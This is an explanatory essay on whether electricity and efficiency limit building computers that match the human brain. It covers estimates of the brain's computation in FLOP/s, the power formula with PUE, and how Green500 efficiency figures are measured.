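# Power and Energy Efficiency as Limits on Human-Brain-Scale Computers

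## What has to be estimated, and the terms used

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The five fastest supercomputers on the June list from TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking, each drew between about 16 and 42 megawatts (million watts), and the top ten was the same in the November 2026 list. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) put the gap between the brain and the largest machine at more than a million-fold, and add that the machine still does not approximate human intelligence.

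Some people infer from this gap that electricity and the heat it produces will decide when anyone can build a computer that matches the brain. Stiefel and Coggan (2023) make a strong related claim in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They think artificial superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because its computations would need far more energy than civilisation can supply.

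The million-fold gap compares power but not the work done. Nobody has yet measured the brain's output in a unit that also applies to computers. Chiel and colleagues acknowledge that the brain's efficiency may stay unknown until someone establishes a biological counterpart to the computer's basic operation. Stiefel and Coggan have named this counterpart the BioFlop. Testing the efficiency claim therefore means splitting it into quantities that can be estimated separately.

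A brain-scale computer is one that can do as much computation as a human brain, on whichever estimate of the brain's computation is being used. The term covers only hardware. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder then named Open Philanthropy, stresses that a big enough machine still needs the right software, which may be very hard to create. Producing that software by training (adjusting a system on large amounts of data until it performs well) can also take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10^10 operations to label one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. The power question concerns running the software at the speed a brain runs.

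### Operations, precision and the parts of a neuron

An operation is one step of a computation, and what counts as a step depends on the level of detail chosen. The usual choice is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation (6,200 is 6.2 × 10^3). Each FLOP consists of many simpler logic steps inside the chip, so counting those steps instead would give a much larger number. Computing speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). An exascale machine reaches 10^18 FLOP/s, a billion billion.

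Precision is the number of bits (binary digits) a computer uses to store each number. A 64-bit number, FP64 for short, carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, FP16 about three, and FP8 little more than one. An operation on fewer bits uses less energy because the chip has less to store and move, and because the size of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, as the work of long multiplication does. Current hardware offers 64-, 32-, 16- and 8-bit arithmetic, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and the same machines run several times faster on a benchmark that mixes precisions than in FP64 alone. A speed in FLOP/s is therefore incomplete without its precision. The exascale label assumes FP64.

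A neuron is a cell specialised to receive and send electrical and chemical signals. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, usually across a very thin gap. A spike is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold.

A synaptic event is one spike arriving at one synapse, and it is the unit usually used to translate between the two vocabularies. Simple models give each synapse a weight, a single number for how strongly an arriving spike pushes the receiving neuron towards or away from firing. A computer can then treat the event as a lookup followed by an addition. Whether this captures everything that matters is disputed. Carlsmith lists several other kinds of signalling that it leaves out, including chemicals that spread widely between cells and direct electrical links between neurons.

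### Watts, joules and operations per joule

A joule is an amount of energy, roughly what it takes to lift a small apple by a metre. A watt is a rate of energy use, equal to one joule per second. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives the brain's consumption as about 400 kilocalories a day. At 4,184 joules per kilocalorie, that is about 1.67 million joules a day. Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 19.4 joules per second, or about 20 watts.

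Power and energy are often confused, but power is the relevant figure for whether a site could run a brain-scale computer at all. Utilities bill for energy, in kilowatt-hours of 3.6 million joules each. Cables, transformers and cooling plants have limits in watts, and exceeding one of these limits for even a minute is a problem, however little energy the machine used the day before.

Efficiency ties speed to power. It is the number of operations per second that a machine delivers for each watt it draws, and since a watt is a joule per second, the seconds cancel:

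FLOPS per watt = (operations / second) ÷ (joules / second) = operations / joule

"FLOPS per watt" and "operations per joule" are two names for the same quantity. The common unit is the GFLOPS/W, a billion operations per joule. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that a Chinese supercomputer runs at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s and draws about 42.2 megawatts. Dividing the speed by the power gives 52 billion operations per joule, which agrees with the 52.07 GFLOPS/W that TOP500 publishes.

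The inverse of this figure is the energy used per operation, in this case about 19 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules). The arithmetic itself accounts for very little of that. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures reviewed by Dally and colleagues: adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, or 0.02 picojoules, while fetching those numbers from memory can take about 1,300 picojoules, some 64,000 times more. LineShine's 19 picojoules, for 64-bit work, falls between the two. It can be well below the energy of a memory fetch because the benchmark, High Performance Linpack (HPL), solves one large dense system of linear equations and reuses each number many times after fetching it. A program that went to memory for every operation would be much less efficient on the same hardware, so a careful estimate of efficiency has to name both the machine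 and the program.

### The formula

Three quantities give the power that a brain-scale computer would need:

**facility power = (operations per second required ÷ operations per joule) × PUE**

The part in brackets is the IT power, the power the computing equipment itself draws. Dividing operations per second by operations per joule gives joules per second, or watts. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility power divided by the IT power. It accounts for cooling, losses in transformers and power supplies, and everything else on the site. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead.

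The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. If a task needs 10^18 operations per second and the machine performs 10^11 operations per joule (100 GFLOPS/W), the IT power is 10^18 ÷ 10^11 = 10^7 watts, or 10 megawatts. If the site has a PUE of 1.2, the facility power is 10 × 1.2 = 12 megawatts.

An error in any of the three quantities changes the answer by the same factor. If the task needs ten times as many operations, the answer rises from 12 to 120 megawatts, and if the machine is ten times as efficient, it falls to 1.2. PUE can change the answer much less, since a perfect site would save only 2 of the 12 megawatts. Published estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so most of the uncertainty comes from the number of operations. Engineers know the machine's efficiency and the PUE far better.

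The formula can also give the computing speed that a known power supply allows. A site with 60 megawatts available and a PUE of 1.2 can supply 50 megawatts to computing equipment, which at 100 GFLOPS/W performs 5 × 10^18 operations per second. This calculation is often more useful, since an operator tends to know the size of the grid connection and wants to know how large a machine it can support.

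The arithmetic rests on two assumptions. The first is that the machine keeps pace with the brain. At a tenth of the speed it would need a tenth of the power, but the same energy for the same thinking. The second is that the processors stay busy. Carlsmith assumes, as an idealisation, that memory and the links between parts of the machine are ample enough to keep every arithmetic unit at work, but warns that this is often false in AI and brain modelling. A processor waiting for data still draws power, so a machine short of memory bandwidth (the rate at which data can reach the processors) will use more energy for the same work than the formula predicts.

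### What it means for a limit to bind

A computer can need a lot of power without power being the binding constraint, which is the limit that currently stops a total from being larger. Suppose a cake takes three eggs and 200 grams of flour, and a kitchen has six eggs and two kilograms of flour. The cook can make two cakes, and more flour would not help, so eggs are the binding constraint. With thirty more eggs, there would be enough eggs for twelve cakes but flour for only ten, so flour would become the binding constraint.

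Building and running a computer takes chips, memory, money, electricity, cooling, and time. Power is the binding limit if more megawatts would let someone build a larger machine today, and more chips or money without the megawatts would not. Carlsmith mentions a case in which memory was the limit and more electricity would not have helped. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, running a simulation of a brain, lacked the memory to store the strengths of all its synapses, which would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

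A builder who could get the power but cannot afford the electricity bill is limited by money. Calling this a power limit is misleading, because electricity is only one of the builder's costs. Cheaper electricity would allow a somewhat larger machine, but so would cheaper chips.

### Three aims that people confuse

"Matching the brain" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one of them often turns up in arguments about another.

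One aim is to match the brain's computation at any power. The formula then gives a running cost, and the builder needs to know whether enough chips exist and whether the machine will work. With the invented numbers above, a 12-megawatt machine fully achieves this aim.

A stricter aim is to match the brain's computation within the power that a site can obtain. The grid connection or power station must supply the 12 megawatts, and the cooling must remove the same amount of heat. A site with 15 megawatts can do this, but a site with 8 has to wait for more efficient machines or a bigger connection. The claim that electricity and heat determine when a brain-scale computer can be built is about this aim.

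The strictest standard is 20-watt parity, which means matching the brain's computation on the brain's power. The invented machine misses it by a factor of 600,000. To do 10^18 operations per second on 20 watts, with no overhead, it would need 5 × 10^16 operations per joule, or 50 million GFLOPS/W.

Parity is a sensible goal for people who want computers to waste less energy, and for anything that runs on its own battery. Chiel and colleagues cite the million-fold gap as a reason for industry to study how neurons save energy. But a machine can be a million times less efficient than the brain and still run at a site with enough megawatts, so the gap alone is not evidence that a brain-scale computer is far off.

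The 20-watt figure is also less certain than it looks. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, repeated it as recently as October, while Stiefel and Coggan use 12 watts. *Synapses* gives the brain's oxygen consumption as about 49 millilitres a minute, or about 16 watts at roughly 20 joules per millilitre. All of these figures cover everything the brain does, including keeping its cells alive. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, cite about 3 watts for computing and communication alone. A brain also needs a body, much as a computer needs a building. A resting adult uses 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute, or about 83 watts, which is arguably the nearest biological equivalent of facility power. Using 3 watts instead of 83 changes the parity target by a factor of nearly thirty. That is small beside the invented machine's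 shortfall of 600,000, but it would matter a great deal to an engineer whose machine was within a factor of ten of the target.

### The order of the choices

A forecaster first chooses the aim, which determines what the final number will be compared with. The forecaster then decides how much computation counts as a brain, in operations per second at a stated precision. The next step is to take an efficiency figure from a real machine and correct it for the difference between the program that machine ran and the work a brain-scale computer would do. Dividing the computation by the efficiency and multiplying by a PUE gives the facility power, and for the middle aim the forecaster compares this with what an actual site can supply. If the total is too large, the forecaster chooses a rate of efficiency improvement to turn the shortfall into a date. The last step is to ask whether chips, memory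 or money would have stopped the machine sooner. The main risk in changing this order is choosing an efficiency before knowing the precision and the kind of work, because the division still gives a number when the two figures count different kinds of operation.

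## Choosing how much computation counts as brain-scale

Published estimates of the brain's computation range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. Disagreements about neuroscience explain part of the spread, but much of it arises because people are estimating different things. Some estimate how much computation would be enough to do the brain's work by any means. Others estimate how much computation it would take to simulate the brain's physical parts, down to single molecules in the highest estimates.

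Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and looked for a number of FLOP/s large enough for any cognitive task a human brain can perform. That number may not be the minimum. Similarly, if the only bridge an engineer knows of across a river contains 100,000 bricks, that many is enough for a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer.

Carlsmith used four methods, and their ranges differ so much that "Carlsmith's estimate" can mean several numbers.

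| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between the brain's cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional, from the retina | Models of the tissue at the back of the eye | 10^12 to 10^20 |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | Image-recognition software | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | The brain's power and the physics of erasing information | at most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
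| Communication | How fast the brain moves information | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These are the judgements of one person, who is not a neuroscientist, found no consensus among the experts, and warns that the choice of interviewees may have favoured low figures.

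### Counting synaptic events

The mechanistic method carries the most weight in Carlsmith's report. Its premise is that whatever happens inside a cell matters to behaviour only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces the signals can ignore the rest. Most of the signals pass through synapses, so the basic sum is:

**operations per second = synapses × average firing rate × operations per synaptic event**

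Most estimates of the number of synapses fall between 10^14 and 10^15. The count is uncertain because synapses show up only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. Carlsmith uses a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

The low figure for the last input, the number of operations per spike at a synapse, is one. A spike either happens or does not, so a computer only has to add the synapse's weight, without multiplying. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, since one study found that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits and other work suggests fewer. The high figure of 100 covers a proposal by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who allows 40 operations for modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and it leaves room for complications nobody has worked out.

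| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOPs per synaptic event | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| **Total FLOP/s** | **10^13** | **10^15** | **10^17** |

The middle column takes the midpoint of each of Carlsmith's ranges on a logarithmic scale. Moving either the synapse count or the firing rate from low to high increases the total tenfold, while moving the FLOPs per event increases it a hundredfold, so FLOPs per event matters most. Its value depends on how much of a synapse's behaviour a model can safely leave out, which better microscopes would not settle.

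The formula also counts no computation for a synapse that receives no spike, a choice that can matter more than any of the three inputs. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, often every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. Each synapse is then updated 1,000 times a second instead of 0.1 to 1 times, which brings the total to 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even with only one operation per update. Carlsmith treats the extra updates as an engineering problem because the brain's task does not require them.

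Many older estimates use the same formula, which counts synaptic events. Nick Bostrom got 10^17 operations per second in 1998, and Max Tegmark got 10^15 in 2017. Carlsmith found that such estimates range from 10^12 to 10^17, mostly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. Their agreement on the method is weak evidence for it, because they would all be wrong if counting synaptic events were the wrong way to measure a brain's computation.

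### What the brain's energy allows

Energy limits how often neurons fire, because after every spike a neuron uses energy to pump ions (charged atoms) back across its membrane. According to Carlsmith, Peter Lennie's 2003 figures give an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, or 0.94 if every assumption favours spikes that use little energy. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) puts the ceiling at 3.1 instead of 1.8.

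Both ceilings are far below the 100 spikes per second used in several older estimates, including Bostrom's. Some neuroscientists still use 10 spikes per second. Carlsmith thinks that rate is possible only if Lennie is wrong by a factor of ten or more, and it would raise the top of the mechanistic range to 10^18.

Signalling uses a small part of the brain's energy. In the budget Sandberg takes from Lennie, 28% goes to maintaining the resting voltage of neurons and 10% to doing the same for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Spikes use about 13%, and releasing and recycling neurotransmitters, together with moving calcium, uses about 1%. Carlsmith lists a further 13% for reversing the sodium and potassium flows that spikes cause.

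Sandberg also describes a simpler sum by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, which reaches the brain's 20 watts from two products:

- 10^11 neurons × 1 spike per second × 10^-10 joules = 10 watts
- 10^15 synapses × 1 signal per second × 10^-14 joules = 10 watts

The energies come from counting molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. A spike uses about 10^9 molecules and a synaptic transmission about 10^5, and each molecule supplies roughly 10^-19 joules.

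Meier's sum matches the brain's 20 watts more closely than it should. It leaves out the energy needed to maintain resting voltages, and it gives synapses half the energy budget, whereas Lennie gives them about a hundredth. Sandberg considers the two accounts not far apart, but that seems to understate the difference. The sum is still useful for setting an upper limit, since a brain that spent all 20 watts on synapses, at Meier's energy per event, could support only 2 × 10^15 synaptic events per second.

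Ralph Merkle had reached the same number in 1989 from the energy needed to send a spike along a nerve fibre. In an insulated fibre, the spike jumps between gaps in the insulation called nodes of Ranvier. Merkle assumed each jump uses 5 × 10^-15 joules, so 10 watts of usable power is enough for 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. He thought this was about equal to the number of synaptic operations per second, and his final estimate was 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second.

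All these calculations put an upper limit on how many events the brain has enough energy for, but they do not show how many operations a computer needs to reproduce one event, which is the input with the widest range.

### What a single addition might miss

A neuron also has to turn its inputs into a decision to fire or not. Neurons are thousands of times rarer than synapses, so this might look cheap. But a model may have to work out each neuron's state every millisecond or more often, and that makes up the difference. The cost depends on the model:

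| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The simple unit in artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, which follows ion currents through the membrane | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |
| A deep neural network trained to imitate a detailed cortical neuron | 2 × 10^10 | about 2 × 10^21 |

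Carlsmith regards the Hodgkin-Huxley model as more than is needed and uses it for the high end of the estimates. Simpler models predict real spikes fairly well in some experiments, but many of those experiments inject current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, the branches where most signals arrive.

The last row is the best evidence for a much higher figure. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues built a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron and trained neural networks to predict its output to the millisecond, which took seven layers. When they removed the currents from NMDA receptors, one hidden layer was enough, so the extra layers seem to be needed because of what those receptors do in the dendrites.

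Carlsmith finds this suggestive but discounts it for two reasons. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought a smaller network might work. Also, the size of a model that predicts something is a poor guide to what the thing can do. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it.

Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave a reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and passes the sum through one nonlinear step (a curve or threshold) at 10 FLOPs, the total is 1,010 FLOPs. If the neuron instead has ten branches, each of which adds 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear step before the cell body combines the results, the total is only 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, they cannot have more branches than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

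This argument compares two models that both process every input at every time step, whereas Carlsmith's main estimate counts computation only for spikes. If a model has to recompute 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond while spikes arrive much less often, the branches could multiply the required computation by 100 or 1,000.

The amount of computation needed for learning is also very uncertain. Some simple rules, in which a synapse strengthens or weakens according to activity on either side of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run one. Carlsmith thinks 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event would cover learning too, but nobody knows what rule the brain uses. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggests that the brain may also tune its ion channels, which let ions through the membrane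 and far outnumber synapses.

Carlsmith expects the brain's other forms of signalling to add little to the computation required. Some chemical messengers reach whole groups of cells at once, and a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but each uses only about 3% as much energy.

Direct electrical links between neurons are a harder case because a model may have to update them at every time step. If ordinary synapses receive about one spike a second and each step lasts a millisecond, electrical links would need to be about a thousand times rarer than synapses to avoid dominating the computation. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to consider them minor.

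The count could also be too high. Noisy neurons may duplicate one another's work, and one study suggests that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower count more convincing than those for a higher one. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also starts from the mechanistic method and argues for modestly smaller numbers.

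### Scaling up from a part of the brain

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job software can already do, at least roughly, and scales up the amount of computation the software uses to the whole brain. This avoids having to decide how much biological detail to simulate.

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from the retina, which sends its output along about a million nerve fibres. He assumed that each fibre signals an edge or a movement ten times a second, and that each detection takes about 100 calculations. That makes 10^9 calculations per second for the retina. The brain is between a thousand and a million times the size of the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy or synapses, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain.

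Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual spikes need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, and the same scaling gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence for a high figure, because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large.

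Another estimate starts from the visual cortex. The efficient image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOPs per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. In Carlsmith's middle case, this kind of recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex, which holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. The classifier therefore does the work of 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and scaling up gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith multiplies this by 100 because people recognised objects more reliably than the classifier did, and reaches 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

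Carlsmith admits to making up both the 1% and the factor of 100. The fraction may not have a true value, and Carlsmith compares estimating it to asking what share of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

### Limits from energy and communication

The limit method uses the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit can take. At that energy per bit, a 20-watt brain could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every operation erased just one bit, that would also be the brain's maximum in FLOP/s. Allowing for 8-bit numbers lowers the maximum to about 10^21, and allowing for the way current chips multiply lowers it to about 10^19. Sandberg's calculation gives 1.6 × 10^22 instead of 7 × 10^21 because its value for the Landauer limit is less than half the correct one at body temperature.

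In theory a machine can carry out long computations while erasing very few bits, and the brain might do some of its work that way, so the number of bits the brain can erase is not a strict upper limit on the computation needed to match it. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked still expected the true requirement to be well below that number, often by several orders of magnitude.

The communication method starts from how fast the brain moves information. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's summary of the longer report, describes an estimate by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The estimate uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how quickly a computer can follow links through a large random network. AI Impacts counts each spike that crosses a synapse as one link followed, which gives the brain about 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14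 TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers delivered 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, and multiplying by that ratio gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Converting TEPS to FLOP/s by multiplication assumes that the brain balances calculation and communication as a supercomputer does, and there is little reason to expect that. The adviser Paul Christiano compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100 graphics processor and judged the brain's to be no better. By that comparison, the brain might need 10^14 FLOP/s or less, at most a hundredth of the AI Impacts figure. The TEPS figure is more reliable than the FLOP/s figure derived from it, because it is essentially a count of synaptic events.

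### Levels of biological detail

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, wrote a roadmap for copying a brain into software. A copy has to keep the brain's structure, so they estimated a cost for each level of detail a copy might need. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces three of the levels and Carlsmith gives the others:

| What the copy reproduces | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
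| Averaged activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes (a spiking neural network) | 10^18 |
| Electrical behaviour in detail (electrophysiology) | 10^22 |
| The cell's chemistry (the metabolome) | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants placed the necessary level of detail somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. The computation required at those two levels differs by a factor of ten million, and people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample.

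The forecast date also depends heavily on the level of detail simulated. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing power for each level. If prices followed the supercomputer trend, the years were 2019 for the spiking network, 2033 for electrophysiology and 2044 for the metabolome. On the slower trend for ordinary computers, they were 2042, 2068 and 2087.

Carlsmith noticed that the spiking-network figure does not match the method used for the rest of the table. Multiplying 10^15 synapses by 10 FLOPs and 1,000 time steps per second gives 10^19, but the table lists 10^18.

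### How the choice goes wrong

The computation needed to simulate the brain's ion channels is a different quantity from the computation needed to do the brain's work. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a V100, a chip whose capacity is known. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might budget one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, some 200,000 times less.

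Similarly, when programmers simulated the 6502, a 1970s processor, transistor by transistor, it ran at about a thousandth of its original speed on a computer with a clock about a thousand times faster. Each clock cycle of the chip therefore took about a million cycles to simulate. In the same way, simulating a brain's electrical behaviour could take 10^22 operations per second while 10^15 is enough to do what the brain does.

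A model can also have too little detail, so that it takes less computation but leaves out something the animal needs. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. Computing power was apparently not the main obstacle.

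The other common mistake is to choose a figure because it gives the answer one wants. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer as capable as a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10^13 watts), about half the power humanity uses, and that matching the brain's efficiency would take about 120 years. He did not say how much computation he assumed.

Sandberg worked backwards from an average of 25 nanojoules per operation and got 4 × 10^20 operations per second. The only estimate close to this in the 2008 roadmap came from counting the brain's proteins as processors. At the same energy per operation, 10^15 operations per second would take 25 megawatts. Sandberg commented that assuming an operations count and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want".

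Whether a figure is conservative depends on its purpose. Sandberg once used 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP/s "to be on the safe side". A high figure is cautious for someone promising to build a brain-scale computer soon, but a low figure is cautious for someone worried about what such a computer might do, because it implies the computer could be built sooner.

Forecasts about AI can also be less relevant than they look. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on their number. But Shiller mostly counts the roles that digital minds might fill, and defines a digital mind by traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, so a system could qualify with far more or far less computation than a brain.

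### Three reference targets

Since no single figure is safe, the power calculation needs to run on several. Three of them cover most of the serious disagreement.

**10^15 FLOP/s** is the estimate for a computer that does the brain's work without copying its biology. Carlsmith thinks this is more likely than not enough, and it matches the middle column of the synaptic count. It assumes low-precision arithmetic, perhaps 8 bits, and a machine that wastes little computation on silent synapses.

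**10^18 FLOP/s** represents a simulation that keeps the brain's wiring and tracks the spikes of individual neurons. It is the roadmap's figure for a spiking network, and it is also the computation needed to update 10^15 synapses every millisecond at one FLOP each. At ten FLOPs per update, the simulation would need 10^19 FLOP/s, so this target could be ten times too low.

**10^22 FLOP/s** represents simulating the electrical behaviour of neurons in detail. Carlsmith thinks the brain's tasks are unlikely to require more than 10^21 FLOP/s, and 10^22 is also slightly more than the number of bits the brain could erase per second on 20 watts. The 10^22 figure is best read as the computation needed to imitate the brain's physics on a digital machine, which might be necessary if no simpler model works. On the same hardware, it needs ten million times as much power as the 10^15 target.

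## Reading an efficiency figure from the Green500

To convert any of the three targets into watts, a forecaster divides it by the efficiency of a real machine. The usual source for that efficiency is the Green500, which ranks the machines on the TOP500 list by speed per watt instead of speed. The speed is measured with HPL, so the figures count FP64 operations.

The speed and efficiency rankings look very different. LineShine, the fastest machine on the June 2026 list, came 50th on TOP500's efficiency table. KAIROS, a small machine at the University of Toulouse, came first on that table and 445th for speed.

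### Where the ranking came from

Wu-chun Feng and Kirk Cameron, computer scientists at Virginia Tech, launched the Green500 in 2007. *Trends in Energy-Efficient Computing*, a paper by Subramaniam, Saunders and colleagues, including Feng, describes the aim as making supercomputer builders care as much about operations per watt as about speed.

Many owners had never measured their machines' power use, so Feng and Cameron estimated it from the hardware specifications. Specifications tend to give the maximum power that equipment can draw, and a computer running HPL usually draws less, so the estimates tended to make machines look less efficient than they were. The early lists therefore mix measured and estimated figures, and a jump in a system's efficiency between editions may only mean that a measurement had replaced an estimate.

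TOP500 now runs the Green500 too, and operators submit data for both rankings through one website, but some still provide no power figure. Microsoft's Eagle, the seventh-fastest machine in June 2026, has none and is missing from the hundred most efficient systems, even though dozens of machines with the same Nvidia H100 processors are there.

### What HPL computes

HPL solves its equations by the method taught in school, which is to eliminate one unknown at a time. Take two equations:

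- 2x + y = 5
- 4x + 5y = 13

Subtracting twice the first equation from the second removes x and leaves 3y = 3, so y = 1. Putting that back into the first equation gives x = 2. The elimination is called LU factorisation, and putting known values back in is called backward substitution. HPL does the same for millions of equations with random coefficients.

For n equations, the elimination takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and the table of coefficients holds n² numbers. With a million equations, that is 6.7 × 10^17 operations on 10^12 numbers, which fill 8 terabytes of memory at FP64. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 11 minutes. Each number takes part in roughly 670,000 operations, which is why HPL uses so little of its energy to fetch data from memory. The operations per number increase with n, so operators usually choose a problem that nearly fills the machine's memory.

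The score is the operation count divided by the time taken. Operators may tune the software heavily, and the best ones do.

### How an operator measures the power

HPL generates a matrix, factorises it, does backward substitution and checks the answer. According to Subramaniam and colleagues, only the factorisation and substitution count towards the speed, so power must be measured during the same two phases.

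This matters most for machines with accelerators. Subramaniam and colleagues ran HPL on a single server, once on its ordinary processors and once with a GPU, and recorded the power throughout. On the ordinary processors, generating the matrix drew about as much power as solving the equations. With the GPU, the solving phases drew far more power than the rest. Averaging over the whole GPU run would have included long stretches of low power that contributed nothing to the score, making the machine look more efficient than it was.

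They then repeated the test on four connected servers. Power fell towards the end of the solving phases, which had not happened on the single server, so a reading from the last few minutes would also overstate the machine's efficiency.

The rules they set out in 2013 dealt with both problems:

- The meter takes at least one reading per second.
- The readings come from the solving phases and cover at least 20% of them, or one minute if that is longer.
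- Unless the readings cover more than 90% of the solving phases, they must come from the first 90%, which excludes the tail.
- The metered part of the machine draws at least 1 kilowatt.

For a run that spends two hours solving, an operator could take the required 24 minutes of readings anywhere in the first 108. If a machine drew 100 kilowatts for the first hour and 90 for most of the second, taking the readings in the second hour instead of the first would raise the reported efficiency of the same run by 11%. The 1-kilowatt minimum was also lax, since a couple of servers out of hundreds could draw that much. Processors of the same model need different amounts of power for the same work, so scaling up from a sample that happened to need less power made the whole machine look more efficient.

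The current rules, which the Green500 team developed with the Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Working Group, are stricter. They require an average over the entire solving period, including the tail, so operators can no longer choose which window to measure. They also define three quality levels. At Level 1, an operator may still meter only part of the machine, generally at least a tenth, and scale up the result. Level 2 requires a larger sample and adds every subsystem that takes part in the run, though the operator may estimate some of them. Level 3 requires continuous metering of everything that takes part. The TOP500 ranking table has no column for the level, so neighbouring entries can be based on measurements of quite different quality.

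### What the measurement leaves out

The largest omission is cooling outside the servers. The measurement excludes chillers, cooling towers and the pumps that serve the building, as well as losses in the site's transformers. It includes fans inside a server because they draw power through the server's own supply. At the lower levels, it also excludes disks and spare servers that take no part in the run.

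A Green500 figure therefore covers only IT power, which the forecaster still has to multiply by PUE to get the facility's total power. Liquid cooling can also raise a machine's score by more than the energy it saves, because the servers need smaller fans or none, while the power used by the pumps that replace them may not be measured.

### The newest list

In June 2026, KAIROS led the Green500 with 73.28 GFLOPS/W at a speed of 3.05 petaflop/s (3.05 × 10^15 FLOP/s). ROMEO-2025 in France was next with 70.91 GFLOPS/W, followed by an extension to Levante, the German climate-computing centre's supercomputer, with 69.43. All three use BullSequana XH3000 cabinets filled with Nvidia's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one package.

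The ten most efficient machines and their order did not change between June and November 2026, according to Günsch's *Green500*, a report published by the German technology site ComputerBase on the day of the announcement. KAIROS still led with 73.28 gigaflops per watt, and ROMEO-2025 was the only other machine above 70. TOP500 counted only 27 new systems on the whole list, the fewest it has recorded.

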